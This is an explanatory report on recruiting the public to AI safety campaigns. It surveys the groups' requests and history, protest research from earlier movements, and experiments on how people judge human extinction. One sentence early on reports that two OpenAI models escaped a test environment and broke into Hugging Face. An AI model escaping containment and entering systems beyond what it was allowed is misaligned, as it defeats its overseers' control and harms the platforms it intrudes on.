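# Recruiting the public to help steer the transition to advanced AI: what moves people and why most do not respond

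## What the public is being asked to do, and by whom

Steering the transition to advanced AI means influencing how people build AI systems more capable than today's, how fast they do it and under whose control. Governments can do this by passing laws and signing treaties, companies by deciding what to build and release, and researchers by working to make the systems safe. Since 2023, a growing number of organisations have asked ordinary people to take part too. They mostly want people to put pressure on governments and companies, but some also ask for money, a regular time commitment or a change of job.

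### The dangers campaigners have in mind

Many of the appeals centre on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at nearly every mental task. Several leading companies say they aim to build it in the coming decade. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, a petition from a US nonprofit, lists fears that it would leave humans with no economic role, take away their freedoms and control over their own affairs, threaten national security and possibly cause human extinction. The worst of these are existential risks, which are risks of human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. The concern is that an AI might pursue goals its makers never intended, and that they may be unable to stop it if it can outthink them.

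Campaigners can now cite a real incident as well as hypothetical ones. In July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped the company's closed test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September Evan Hubinger, head of alignment stress-testing at the AI company Anthropic, estimated in writing that the chance of AI killing all humans within the next decade is above 10%. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, the web page for a day of US protests, includes that estimate alongside similar warnings from other people at AI companies.

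Other campaigners start with near harms, meaning harms from AI that people already see or expect soon. *Let People Control AI*, the site of the British grassroots group Pull the Plug, lists misinformation, surveillance, the use of copyrighted work to train models, pressure on public services and the spread of data centres. The group's call to march does not mention extinction.

### The requests, from cheapest to dearest

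PauseAI, an international campaign group that wants AI development halted until governments agree on safety rules, sorts its requests by how much time a person can spare. On its sign-up page, it suggests that people with five minutes share posts, people with an hour write letters or hand out flyers, and people with five hours join protests or meet politicians. The top category is for people who can give five days a week. Time is a fair but rough guide to how much a request demands, because some requests also take money. A small donation takes only a minute, and a march can require a train fare as well as a Saturday.

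Signing a petition takes the least effort. The *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. It has 134,015 signatures, according to the Future of Life Institute's list of its open letters. Nothing follows automatically from such a petition, but on the UK Parliament's petition site, the government replies to any petition that reaches 10,000 signatures, and Parliament considers for debate any that reaches 100,000. A petition there on superintelligence, open until 20 September 2026, had 63 signatures at one point.

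Campaigners have removed most of the work of contacting a representative. ControlAI, a group that wants superintelligence banned, offers a set of tools called *How You Can Help*, which it says let people send an email or letter or make a call in one to three minutes. The form on the Future of Life Institute's *Contact your Legislators* finds a person's members of Congress and drafts the message. *Reach Your Officials About AI*, from the Center for AI Safety, a research institute, does much the same and lets senders select the issues to stress. A current example is *Support the AI Kill Switch Act*, a phone script that ControlAI supplied to 5 Calls, a US site for people who want to call Congress. Callers urge their representative to back H.R. 9917, a bill that would require AI companies to keep the means to slow, suspend or shut down their models, report serious incidents and submit systems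 for testing before release. Callers who reach voicemail are asked to leave a full street address so that the office counts the call.

PauseAI tells supporters that emails to politicians are "completely overpowered". ControlAI says it has helped people send more than 195,000 messages to US officials, and it credits messages from the public with part of the support that over 100 UK lawmakers have given its campaign. It is hard to tell how much the messages contributed, because ControlAI's staff were also lobbying in person over the same period. They have briefed more than 300 lawmakers in four countries since November 2024.

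Joining a march takes a day and a willingness to be seen. On 5 December 2026, hundreds of people walked from the BBC's building in Portland Place to Downing Street behind giant heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, according to *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI* (Mills, 2026) and *Hundreds march against the machines in demonstration against Big Tech* (Murden, 2026). Pull the Plug organised the march, and Mills reports that it did so with the climate group Extinction Rebellion. To make it easier to take part, Pull the Plug held a placard-making evening with free food beforehand and offered bus seats at whatever price people could pay.

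Donating is harder to rank by how much it asks of people, because the giver chooses the sum. Pull the Plug has a crowdfunding page. PauseAI's *Take action* offers merchandise as an alternative to donating. Humans in Control, a US group that Vael Gates founded in January 2026, posted its request on LessWrong, a web forum where many people already worry about AI. *Announcing Humans in Control* says that the group aims its work at the broader public but expected to find volunteers, donors and useful introductions among the forum's readers.

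Weekly volunteering is a different commitment because it has a schedule and other people depend on it. PauseAI advertises places on its onboarding, communications and software teams at two to five hours a week for three months. A member of the onboarding team hosts a welcome call every fortnight, writes to newcomers and sometimes talks with them one to one. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, asks for five to ten hours a week in *PauseAI US is looking for local group leaders*, and wants people who already know something about AI governance.

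The most demanding request is to change career. For people who want to "go all in", PauseAI's *Get Involved* lists small grants for local projects, stipends for long-serving volunteers and paid posts. PauseAI also asks people who already work in AI to stop working for AI companies or on making AI more capable. It advises newcomers to alignment, the research field that tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend, to consider switching to advocacy unless they are exceptionally skilled. It thinks too little time remains for them to train for useful research. Other organisations recruit people into alignment research, so someone who has just decided to help can receive contradictory requests.

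PauseAI has written down how it hopes to move people up this ladder. A person hears of the group, visits the website (where every page should encourage joining) and fills in a form. A volunteer then gets in touch and matches the new member with a vacancy. The member signs an agreement and joins a team. PauseAI also advises its organisers to "make big asks", because it thinks people act when they feel in control. ControlAI seems to take a different approach, pointing busy supporters to MicroCommit, a service that offers small tasks to people with five minutes a week. Both approaches are plausible, but they can't both be the best way to use a first conversation with a stranger.

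### Who is asking, and for what

PauseAI, ControlAI, Pull the Plug, Irreplaceable and Humans in Control are campaign groups, and much of their work is recruiting the public. The Future of Life Institute, a charity with a wider programme, also runs petitions, and the Center for AI Safety, a research institute, has a message-writing tool on its website. Established organisations from other causes have started to lend their names too. Irreplaceable's partners for its walkout on 20 October 2026 included the union National Nurses United, the climate group Sunrise Movement, Women's March and the consumer group Public Citizen. According to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026), a report on that day's rally in San Francisco, climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national unions founded Irreplaceable.

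Their demands overlap but differ. PauseAI wants a pause, while ControlAI wants a prohibition. Humans in Control wants a verifiable international agreement not to build AI that people cannot control, and hopes to make safeguards an issue in the 2028 US election. Irreplaceable wants to protect freedoms, share the economic gains and prevent superintelligence. Pull the Plug says it is not against technology or AI. It asks the UK government to fund citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people hear from experts, and to carry out the assemblies' decisions.

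A person who signs for one group has not endorsed another's programme, and the groups do not always endorse each other. In the forum discussion *PauseAI has officially disendorsed PauseAI US*, one participant wondered whether the cause might have room for both a conciliatory and a confrontational campaign.

### From open letters to street campaigns

The first well-known appeals addressed experts, companies and governments. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking AI laboratories to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement saying that the risk of extinction from AI deserved the same priority as pandemics and nuclear war. It carried weight because of its signatories, many of them leading researchers and heads of AI companies. Small street protests were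 already taking place. *Tomorrow the largest AI Safety protest ever* invited people to events in six countries on 21 October 2023.

Little had changed by June 2025, at least in the view of people who study protest. *Where is the AI safety movement?*, an article in Waging Nonviolence by the British research group Social Change Lab, found scattered disputes, such as the 2023 Hollywood strikes and walkouts at Google over military work, but no mass movement connecting them.

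In September 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who have long researched AI risk, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for lay readers whose title gives its conclusion about superintelligence. The book's website has a page that helps readers contact their representatives. One blogger, a Portland resident, recommended the page in *my letter to my representatives on super ai* (apriiori, 2025), which included such a letter and called it a short break from "habitual passivism".

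On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute launched its *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) lists Prince Harry, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, the former adviser to Donald Trump, among the early signatories. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. Members of the public could also sign.

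In 2026 the campaigns moved onto the streets:

- **28 February:** PauseAI's UK branch, Pull the Plug and others marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Google and Meta. PauseAI (2026) called it the largest protest yet to focus specifically on AI.
- **August:** Irreplaceable launched in the United States.
- **September:** Campaigners gathered at Downing Street. IBTimes UK's *'10% Chance of Extinction'* (2026) reported the protest nine days after Hubinger had published the estimate in its headline.
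- **20 October:** Irreplaceable held its walkout in cities and on campuses across the United States.
- **21 November:** PauseAI held a rally that it described as its largest to date.
- **5 December:** Pull the Plug led the March Against the Machines.

Experts continued to speak out during this time. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help prepare a plan for slowing AI down (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). ControlAI cites their letter in its phone script for the Kill Switch Act, so insiders' warnings to officials are now also used to recruit the public.

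### Four terms and three questions

Concern about AI is common in surveys, but few people have acted on it. The mobilisation gap is the difference between the number of people who share a concern and the number who act on it. The director of Social Change Lab used the phrase in a funding application on Manifund, a site where donors choose projects to fund, and described the problem as a failure "to convert passive concern into active participation". According to the application, there was almost no empirical research on how to mobilise people around AI governance.

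Salience is how important a person considers an issue relative to others, whatever their opinion on it. Someone can sincerely want superintelligence banned but care more about rent, and their concern about rent will then determine how they vote and spend a free evening.

Framing is the choice of which harm or value a message puts first. ControlAI opens its appeal with extinction, and Pull the Plug opens with misinformation and surveillance. Some of the signs outside OpenAI's office on 20 October were about water and data centres. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'*, a report on the February march in London, quotes PauseAI's chief executive, Maxime Fournes, welcoming the mix of concerns. Fournes told the crowd that they did not agree on everything but had all reached the same conclusion, to slow down.

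Stated willingness is what people tell a survey they would do. It can easily differ from what they are observed to do, because ticking a box marked "I would attend a protest" takes almost no effort. Social Change Lab's director planned to measure both by asking people about their intentions and also giving them a petition to sign or a group to join. Much of the research on AI appeals measures only stated willingness, so it deserves less weight.

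To move people, campaigners have to choose which harm to lead with, who should deliver the message and how much to ask, and so far they have chosen largely on instinct. Most people do not respond, even when they agree. The *Waging Nonviolence* article suggested in 2025 that people were "more infatuated with AI than fearful of it", and that the dangers felt too abstract or too distant. That may be right, but it cannot explain why people who are already worried do not act.

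The last question is whether a small number of supporters is enough. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* responds to the objection that public opinion has little influence over decisions about advanced AI by arguing that visible, organised supporters change what is politically feasible. It doesn't say how many supporters that takes. If a committed minority, a small group that keeps working for its position whatever the majority does, can win a policy by itself, campaigners don't need to close the mobilisation gap and can concentrate on supporting the people who already take part. Otherwise, they need to reach a great many people who agree with them but have so far done nothing.

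## Why sympathisers stay at home: theory and field studies of earlier movements

Earlier movements, like AI campaigners, found that people agreed with them but stayed at home. Klandermans notes in *Collective Action* (2015), an overview of research on protest, that even a mass campaign rarely brings out more than a few per cent of the population. Between 2002 and 2010, 6–7% of people in 16 European countries told the European Social Survey that they had joined a lawful demonstration in the past year, and about a quarter had signed a petition. A large mobilisation gap is therefore normal, and much of the explanation probably has nothing to do with AI.

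### Olson's argument

The best-known explanation comes from *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) by the economist Mancur Olson. Movements usually want things that benefit even people who did nothing to bring them about. A law against pollution, for example, cleans the air for everyone. Someone who wants clean air but cares only about their own interests can therefore leave the campaigning to others, which economists call free riding. If everyone reasons like this, nobody campaigns and the air stays dirty. Situations like this, where everyone gains if enough people act but each person is better off leaving it to others, are called collective action problems.

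Put as an inequality, the argument is that a self-interested person acts only if

p × B > C

where B is what the person would gain from the policy, C is what the act costs them, and p is the chance that this one act decides whether the policy comes about. The chance that the campaign succeeds does not appear anywhere, because a person who stays at home enjoys its success too. What counts is the chance that the campaign would have failed without this one person, and in a large campaign that chance is minute.

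Suppose, to use invented figures, that a supporter values a pause in AI development at £10,000 and that marching for it costs them £100 in train fares and lost free time. If one extra marcher has a one-in-a-million chance of changing the government's mind, the supporter's expected benefit, p × B, is a penny, or one ten-thousandth of the cost.

Suppose the same supporter considers a petition on the UK Parliament's site. Signing takes two minutes, worth perhaps 50p. In formal terms, one signature matters only if the total would otherwise stop at 99,999, one short of the threshold for a debate. If the chance of that is one in 100,000, and the chance that the debate leads to a pause is one in 1,000, then p is one in 100 million and p × B is a hundredth of a penny, one five-thousandth of the cost.

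Signing the petition takes 1/200th of the effort of joining the march, but its influence per unit of effort is only twice as high, because a signature also has less influence. Olson's argument still applies when campaigners make a request easier, as ControlAI has done with its one-minute tools, unless the easier act keeps most of the influence of the harder one.

The answer changes for someone who counts gains to other people. If the supporter values the pause at £10 for each of the roughly 70 million people in the UK, B rises to £700 million. The march then returns £700 and the petition £7, so both are worth doing. Olson's argument is about self-interest, so it ought to have little force over human extinction, because preventing it would benefit everyone. But this helps campaigners only if people weigh strangers' interests in this way when deciding whether to take part, and most people probably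 don't.

Olson's remedy was the selective incentive, a reward that goes only to people who take part. *Micromobilization*, a textbook chapter on how people join movements, distinguishes three kinds of reward: material ones such as a T-shirt or a job, the pleasure of company and friends' approval, and the satisfaction of doing what one thinks is right. Cesar Chavez, who organised farm workers in the United States, attracted members with a credit union, a consumer co-operative and advice on citizenship. Pull the Plug offers similar rewards on a smaller scale, with free food and cheap bus seats. According to the chapter, material rewards generally explain less about who takes part than the other two kinds do.

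If the satisfaction of doing right counts as a reward, the inequality fits any behaviour and no longer predicts anything. Klandermans also objects that Olson's argument explains why people stay at home but does badly at explaining why some take part. He adds that somebody has to provide the selective incentives, which is itself a contribution that everyone would rather leave to others. His third objection is that the theory assumes people decide alone, without friends who might talk them into taking part or hold them to a promise.

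Klandermans and Olson also disagree about whether expecting a big crowd gives a supporter more or less reason to go. On Olson's logic it gives less, since one more person will hardly matter, while Klandermans argues that it gives more, because a small march is unlikely to achieve anything. People who expect a poor turnout stay at home and so produce one. Threshold models of crowds describe this feedback formally.

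Both may be right, but about different requests. Klandermans's account seems to suit marches, where size matters most, while Olson's seems to suit the steady work behind them. The sociologist Pamela Oliver found that long-term activists know they are giving most sympathisers a free ride, and carry on because they think nobody else would do the job. In a town with no campaign group, one person may well determine whether one exists. Serving as a local leader, as PauseAI US asks volunteers to do, takes far more time than joining a march, but volunteers have much less reason to think someone else will do it.

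### Anger, efficacy and identity

Psychologists have mostly worked from the other end, by asking what is different about the people who do take part. van Zomeren, Postmes and Spears (2008), in *Toward an Integrative Social Identity Model of Collective Action*, pooled 182 independent samples from earlier research. They looked at three things:

- **Injustice:** the belief that others treat one's group unfairly, or anger about it.
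- **Efficacy:** the belief that one's own action, or one's group's, can change the outcome. Most of these studies asked about the group.
- **Identity:** how strongly a person feels part of a group, either the disadvantaged group itself or a movement acting for it.

For each of them, the researchers calculated an average correlation with collective action, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They counted approving of a protest, intending to join it and joining it as collective action. They also separated disadvantages caused by a particular event or decision, such as a rise in tuition fees, from those built into the structure of society, such as discrimination against women.

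| | All studies | Intentions only | Behaviour only | Event-based disadvantage | Structural disadvantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injustice | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Efficacy | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.25 |
| Identity | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.39 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the differences between people that a factor accounts for. Each factor accounts for 12–14% across all the studies, but only 4–9% for behaviour alone. The factors still matter, but less than research that relies on stated willingness suggests.

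The result for efficacy is hard to reconcile with Olson's argument, which implies that a person who is sure a march will work without them will stay at home. In these studies, people who believed in their group's power were more likely to act. They seem to consider whether the group can succeed rather than whether their own presence will decide the outcome.

Anger or resentment about unfair treatment correlated more strongly with collective action (0.49) than the judgement that the treatment was unfair (0.34). Identifying with a movement (0.43) also predicted action better than identifying with the disadvantaged group (0.34). The researchers' explanation is that people who think of themselves as activists feel an inner obligation to turn up.

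In the model that van Zomeren and colleagues built from these results, identity has the largest total effect on action. They tested the model on 27 samples, with 3,084 people in all, in which researchers had measured all three factors. Identity had a direct effect of 0.21 on action. It also raised the sense of injustice (0.26) and efficacy (0.19), each of which had an effect of 0.28 on action. Multiplying the effects along each indirect route gives another 0.07 through injustice and 0.05 through efficacy, so just over a third of identity's total effect comes from making people angrier and more confident.

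These factors may cause people to act, or people may become angry and committed after they join in. The researchers compared studies that could separate cause from effect with studies that could not. The correlations for injustice and efficacy were almost the same in both groups. For identity, they were 0.30 in the first group and 0.41 in the second, a difference that could be due to chance. These results suggest that the factors do lead people to act, but the first group included studies that only followed people over time, which provide weaker evidence than experiments.

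It is less clear that the model applies to extinction. Van Zomeren and colleagues included only protests against a group's disadvantage. If the warnings are right, superintelligence threatens everyone, and people do not often identify with humanity as a whole. According to Klandermans, an identity becomes political when people share a grievance and blame an outside opponent for it. AI campaigners can name such opponents. The London march featured giant heads of Musk and Zuckerberg, who were much more definite targets than a future machine.

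Anger is also hard to arouse, because it depends on somebody having done wrong. The natural response to a future catastrophe is fear, which Klandermans describes as making people avoid action, whereas anger makes them confront someone. In research on migrants, Klandermans and colleagues found that people who felt able to change things were angrier and less afraid. If the same is true of AI, a warning that leaves people feeling helpless could frighten them into doing nothing. That is a guess based on a very different population, and only tests of actual AI messages can show whether it is right.

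Near harms fit the model better. Klandermans's example is a waste incinerator planned next to a neighbourhood, which can make residents think of themselves as a group almost at once. A planned data centre could presumably do the same. The incinerator does not have to be running. *The social psychology of protest* (van Stekelenburg and Klandermans, 2013) includes unexpected threats among the grievances behind protest, along with harms people have already suffered.

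Protesters also don't have to be victims. Van Stekelenburg and Klandermans note that members of powerful groups sometimes take up the cause of weaker ones, and that some protests are about principles rather than interests. People in those protests tend to be expressing outrage more than calculating what they can win. A campaign about extinction could appeal to a principle, for instance that no company may gamble with other people's lives. Supporters would then need to feel that someone is violating it now, whatever happens later.

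### Four steps to a Dutch peace march

In the early 1980s many people in the Netherlands opposed a plan to station nuclear-armed cruise missiles there. Of the movements in this section, theirs most resembles the campaign against superintelligence, because they were protesting about a catastrophe that had not happened and that would have killed people regardless of their politics. The nuclear freeze campaign in the United States took place in the same period.

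The Dutch opposition shows that a danger can draw large protests before it has harmed anyone. A 1983 news report, NZPA's *Princess joins rocket protest*, put the crowd at one march in The Hague at about 500,000, in a country of roughly 14 million. A church-based peace group, the IKV, had spent years building support. The Wilson Center, a US research institute, attributes the IKV's success after 1977 partly to organisation and partly to a message that expressed a worry many people already had.

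Most opponents of the missiles did not march. In a study published in 1987, Klandermans and Dirk Oegema surveyed people about one large demonstration. *Micromobilization* reports that 74% of those surveyed opposed the missiles and 4% took part, or about one opponent in 18.

Klandermans and Oegema divided the path to a demonstration into four steps. A person has to sympathise with the cause, be within reach of the organisers, want to go, and then overcome obstacles such as illness or work. Different people drop out at each step, and organisers need a different remedy for each. For example, a free bus won't help if a supporter thinks marching is pointless, and organisers can't bring out people who never heard about the march by improving their argument.

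The movement found it easier to win sympathy than to turn it into action. Out of every 100 people, it lost 26 who did not oppose the missiles and another 70 who did. Losses that large can occur without a disastrous failure at any single step. If each of the three steps after sympathy had kept 38% of the people who reached it, only 4 of the 74 sympathisers would have remained.

A study of another nuclear danger gives more detail about the later steps. In March 1979 an accident at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania led more than 150,000 people to leave their homes temporarily. Residents set up an organisation to stop the plant from restarting and to monitor the clean-up. The sociologists Edward Walsh and Rex Warland found that only 13% of the residents who agreed with these goals took part in its activities, and they asked the other 87% why not. Here are the answers, regrouped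 by step:

| Where people dropped out | Reasons they gave | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Organisers did not reach them | Did not know the organisation existed (26%); never invited (8%) | 34% |
| They did not want to join | Against joining any group (9%); disliked the tactics (6%); felt powerless (5%); thought others could do it (5%); doubted the problem was serious (4%); social pressures (2%); found the issue too technical (2%) | 33% |
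| Something stood in the way | Family and personal preoccupations (18%); economic pressures (7%) | 25% |
| Other | | 8% |

The grouping is rough. "Preoccupied" can be a polite way of saying "not interested", and people may not like to admit that they left the work to their neighbours. Still, only 5% gave the reason closest to Olson's, that others could do the job, and another 5% felt powerless. Far more had never heard of the organisation, so they were not deliberately free riding.

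Near Three Mile Island, then, the organisation lost about as many sympathisers because it failed to reach them as because it failed to motivate them. The Dutch march probably lost more sympathisers to lack of motivation than to any other cause, since a national movement with churches behind it must have been harder to miss than a new local group. Today's AI campaigns are smaller and newer than the Dutch movement, so in this respect they are more like the Three Mile Island group. They may be losing many sympathisers who don't know there is anything to join.

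The Pennsylvania figures also count against a common explanation for public inaction on AI, that the harm is too abstract. These residents could see the plant and had lived through the accident, and some had fled. Yet seven in eight of those who agreed with the organisation did nothing for it. Visible harm may well help, but it doesn't close the mobilisation gap.

To join the march in the Netherlands, people needed to believe that it would have some effect, but they didn't need to believe that it would stop the missiles. It was enough to think it would push the Dutch government to work against the nuclear arms race. This is somewhat encouraging for AI campaigners. Hardly anyone believes that one march will halt superintelligence, but a supporter might believe that a phone call will help a bill such as the Kill Switch Act. The Dutch marchers had an easier target, though, because their government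 could refuse the planned deployment on Dutch soil, whereas a British or Dutch government has no such power over a model that a company trains in California.

People also needed to know others who were going. Friends, relatives and neighbours influenced who intended to march more than direct contact from a peace organisation did, so the choice of recruitment channel matters. Klandermans writes that organisers can borrow an existing network, such as a union or a church, or build their own. Borrowing is quicker but riskier, because the partner may lose interest or have its own agenda. Building takes longer but is more dependable. Irreplaceable borrowed its partners' networks for its October walkout, while PauseAI has mostly been building its own.

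People who intend to take part in a campaign often don't, even when the action is as small as signing a petition. Walgrave and Klandermans (2010), in *Open Closed Mobilization patterns*, treat helping motivated people past practical barriers as a separate part of an organiser's job, alongside informing and motivating them. Oegema and Klandermans followed people who said they would sign an anti-missile petition. Several months later, 18.2% had changed their minds, and 14.8% of the rest still failed to sign. Overall, about 70 of every 100 people who had intended to sign did so.

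The people who dropped out tended to be less committed, but some strongly committed people failed to sign too. Their surroundings also mattered. Those who changed their minds lacked support from the people around them, and those who meant to sign but didn't had little contact with anyone who had signed.

### Strong beliefs and personal ties

In 1964, civil rights organisations recruited volunteers for Freedom Summer, a project to register Black voters and teach in Mississippi. Most of the volunteers were white students from the North. The work was dangerous, and three civil rights workers were murdered near the start. The sociologist Doug McAdam used the project's application forms to compare 720 applicants who went with 241 who withdrew, all of whom had taken the first few steps towards joining.

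The people who went belonged to more organisations than those who withdrew, had done more civil rights work and had more and closer ties to other participants. All 961 had believed in the cause strongly enough to apply, so belief alone could not explain who went. *Micromobilization* reports that about 90% of the volunteers had already been active in a movement or civic organisation, a higher share than among those who withdrew.

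They were also unusually free to go. Only 22% had full-time jobs, and most of those who did were teachers with the summer off. Fewer than 10% were married and 2% had children. Jobs and families will also limit who can join any campaign that asks for several days a week, however persuasive it is.

McAdam showed that among people who already care a great deal, ties to other participants help distinguish those who act from those who drop out. The comparison can't show that convictions don't matter, because people without strong convictions never applied and so weren't included. Similarly, a study of professional basketball players would find that height explains little about who scores most, because nearly all of them are tall.

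People may also form ties with a movement's members before they come to share its beliefs. *Micromobilization* describes interviews with 34 women activists. Friends, partners or relatives had recruited 26 of them, and the other 8 had become involved on their own initiative. Many of the women said that a change in their beliefs had brought them in, but for most of these the change came after they had met people in the movement. Kristin Luker's research on abortion in the United States found that other people had recruited most pro-choice activists, while pro-life activists were more likely to have sought out the movement themselves, so people with very strong moral convictions can apparently join without being recruited.

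In later work, McAdam and Ronnelle Paulsen concluded that friends make a difference mainly because they approve when a person takes part and disapprove when they don't, and less because they pass on news about events. They also found that past membership of organisations predicted future activism only when someone saw activism as part of who they were and the people around them supported that view. This matches van Zomeren and colleagues' finding about people who identify with a movement.

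Most of this research studied people after they had acted, which makes it hard to tell whether social ties led them to protest or formed through protesting. *From Correlation to Causation* (van Stekelenburg, Anikina and colleagues, 2013) avoided this problem because its first survey happened to come before a protest. It surveyed people in a newly built Dutch neighbourhood within about a month of their moving in, and again two months later. Between the surveys, the city allowed a mosque to hold services in a community building, and residents protested against the decision. People with larger social networks were more likely to join the protest. The cause was very different from civil rights, which suggests that social ties work in much the same way whatever the protest is for.

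This finding seems likely to carry over to AI because it depends on relationships between supporters, not on whether the harm has happened or who its victims are. Most of the Freedom Summer volunteers were not victims themselves. But they risked their lives, and someone deciding whether to join a Saturday march through central London needs less support from friends than they did. Ties may matter even less for a quick email to a representative, although the Dutch petition shows that they can affect whether people sign.

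AI campaigns struggle to mobilise supporters partly because those supporters are scattered. Someone who has just read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* may not know anyone else who plans to act on it. PauseAI gives each newcomer a volunteer to talk to. But people mind letting down a stranger less than letting down a friend, so a campaign might do better by asking each member to bring someone they already know.

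### Gathering names and training activists

For *How Organizations Develop Activists* (2014), the political scientist Hahrie Han studied what organisations can do with the supporters they already have. Han worked with two national associations in the United States, one of environmentalists and one of doctors, whose local chapters ran largely independently. Han told Good Authority, a political science site, that each comparison paired two chapters that worked on the same issue, in similar communities, with similar kinds of members. One chapter in each pair was better at getting people involved, and Han wanted to find out why.

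The chapters differed in how they tried to gain influence. Some relied on what Han calls lone wolves, a few knowledgeable people who wrote submissions and argued with officials while other members looked on. Some were mobilisers, which collected as many names as possible and asked everyone to do quick, easy tasks. Others were organisers, which picked out members who might take on more, gave them real responsibility and coached them to recruit and lead others.

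The most successful chapters combined organising with mobilising, according to the Commons Library's summary of *How Organizations Develop Activists*. Mobilising activates people who are already motivated. Organising makes more people motivated and capable, but it is slow, and a chapter still needs many people to take part when a vote is near.

The distinction between mobilising and organising helps with the disagreement between PauseAI and ControlAI over how much to ask of people. ControlAI's tools are almost purely for mobilising. They suit a bill that comes to a vote next week, and the sender has nothing to do afterwards. PauseAI's welcome calls, team places and signed agreements are closer to organising. On Han's evidence a movement needs both, so it would be a mistake to build a list of 100,000 email senders and never ask any of them to run a meeting.

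Han's evidence is weaker than McAdam's in some ways. It comes from a small number of chapters in two associations, and their methods were not randomly assigned. A chapter with unusually energetic members might take up organising because it has people worth training, and the training could then get credit for results that came from the members' energy. Han also measured how well chapters engaged people, not whether they achieved their political goals, and a lone wolf with the right contacts might change a law when a much more active chapter does not.

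Some people close to the AI campaigns have already taken up the idea. *What can EA community builders learn from citizen groups*, a post on the forum of effective altruism (a movement that seeks the most effective ways of doing good), recommends Han's approach to local organisers. Its evidence is that one national group helped students start new groups and considered the effort a success.

Local chapters have more trouble finding work for new leaders when the danger is in the future and has no identifiable victims. A chapter keeps its new leaders by giving them something to be responsible for, and environmentalists can usually find a river or a planning application nearby. A few companies and governments, mostly far from where the volunteers live, make the decisions about superintelligence. Local AI groups can still lobby their own representative, organise a public meeting or campaign against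 a nearby harm such as a data centre. But a data centre campaign may train activists who care about water and electricity and have no particular view on extinction.

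## How people judge human extinction and the far future: psychological experiments

Supporters see more value in a march if they count its benefit to the whole country, and far more if they also count people who may live centuries from now. Some philosophers and many academics who work on existential risk think everyone should count these future people. Psychologists have tested what the public thinks of this idea.

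### The argument from future lives

The argument is that future people matter morally, that there could be far more of them than there are of us, and that what we do now can affect whether they live and how well. Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) give much the same argument as the basis of longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time.

The case for reducing extinction risk rests mostly on the number of people who could live in the future. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's conservative estimate of at least 10¹⁶ future lives, more than a million for each of the roughly 8 billion people alive today. Expected value theory, a standard account of rational choice, multiplies the size of each outcome by its probability. A policy that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million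 therefore saves 10 billion lives in expectation (10¹⁶ ÷ 1,000,000). By this measure, it is worth more than a policy certain to save a billion people.

This argument sounds esoteric partly because hardly anyone chooses a charity or a political party by multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous number. If humanity dies out, the future people in the calculation never exist, so nobody can picture them or feel sorry for them. The argument also assumes that adding happy people makes the world better. When Schubert and colleagues asked 183 Americans whether it does, the average answer was 4.45 on a scale from 1 to 7, close to neutral.

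*Population ethical intuitions* (Caviola, Althaus and colleagues, 2022) reports that participants thought it good to create happy people and bad to create unhappy ones. Stijn Bruers, who assessed the paper in *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022*, had only weak confidence in this result, because people's views may depend on which populations they are choosing between.

But people don't have to accept any of this to want to prevent extinction. A 5% chance of killing the 8 billion people alive today amounts to 400 million expected deaths. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* warns those same people, and they can take it seriously without having any view about the far future.

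### Is extinction worse than losing most of humanity?

The philosopher Derek Parfit devised a way to find out whether someone cares about the lost future as well as the deaths. As Schubert (2019) explains in the blog post *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, Parfit compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thought the difference between the two wars was greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because only the last outcome ends humanity's future, but he expected most people to disagree.

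Schubert and colleagues tested this with small changes. They replaced the wars with unspecified catastrophes and had the lesser one kill 80% of people, so that recovery would seem plausible. Participants ranked three outcomes: no catastrophe, the lesser catastrophe and extinction. Those who ranked them in that order, from best to worst, then said whether the difference was greater between the first and second outcomes or between the second and third. Going by deaths alone, the first difference is four times the second, so anyone who chooses the second must think extinction uniquely bad for some other reason.

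Participants were randomly assigned to see different versions. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe left people unable to have children but killed nobody. A third added a reminder to consider the long-term consequences, explaining that humanity could recover from losing 80% of its people but not from losing them all. In the last version, humanity would have a very long future without war, crime or sadness if it survived.

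Here are the shares who found extinction uniquely bad, among those who gave the expected ranking:

| Version | UK public | US public | Oxford students | People devoted to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| No deaths, but no children | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder of the long term | 50% | 39% | | |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

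Parfit was right about most people. They seem to concentrate on the victims, because more of them notice the loss of a species when no humans die. (The American result for childlessness could be due to chance.)

The reminder roughly doubled the share who found extinction uniquely bad, which suggests that many people had not thought about the future. It may also have hinted at the answer the researchers wanted, since it was an instruction, printed in bold, to remember the long-term consequences.

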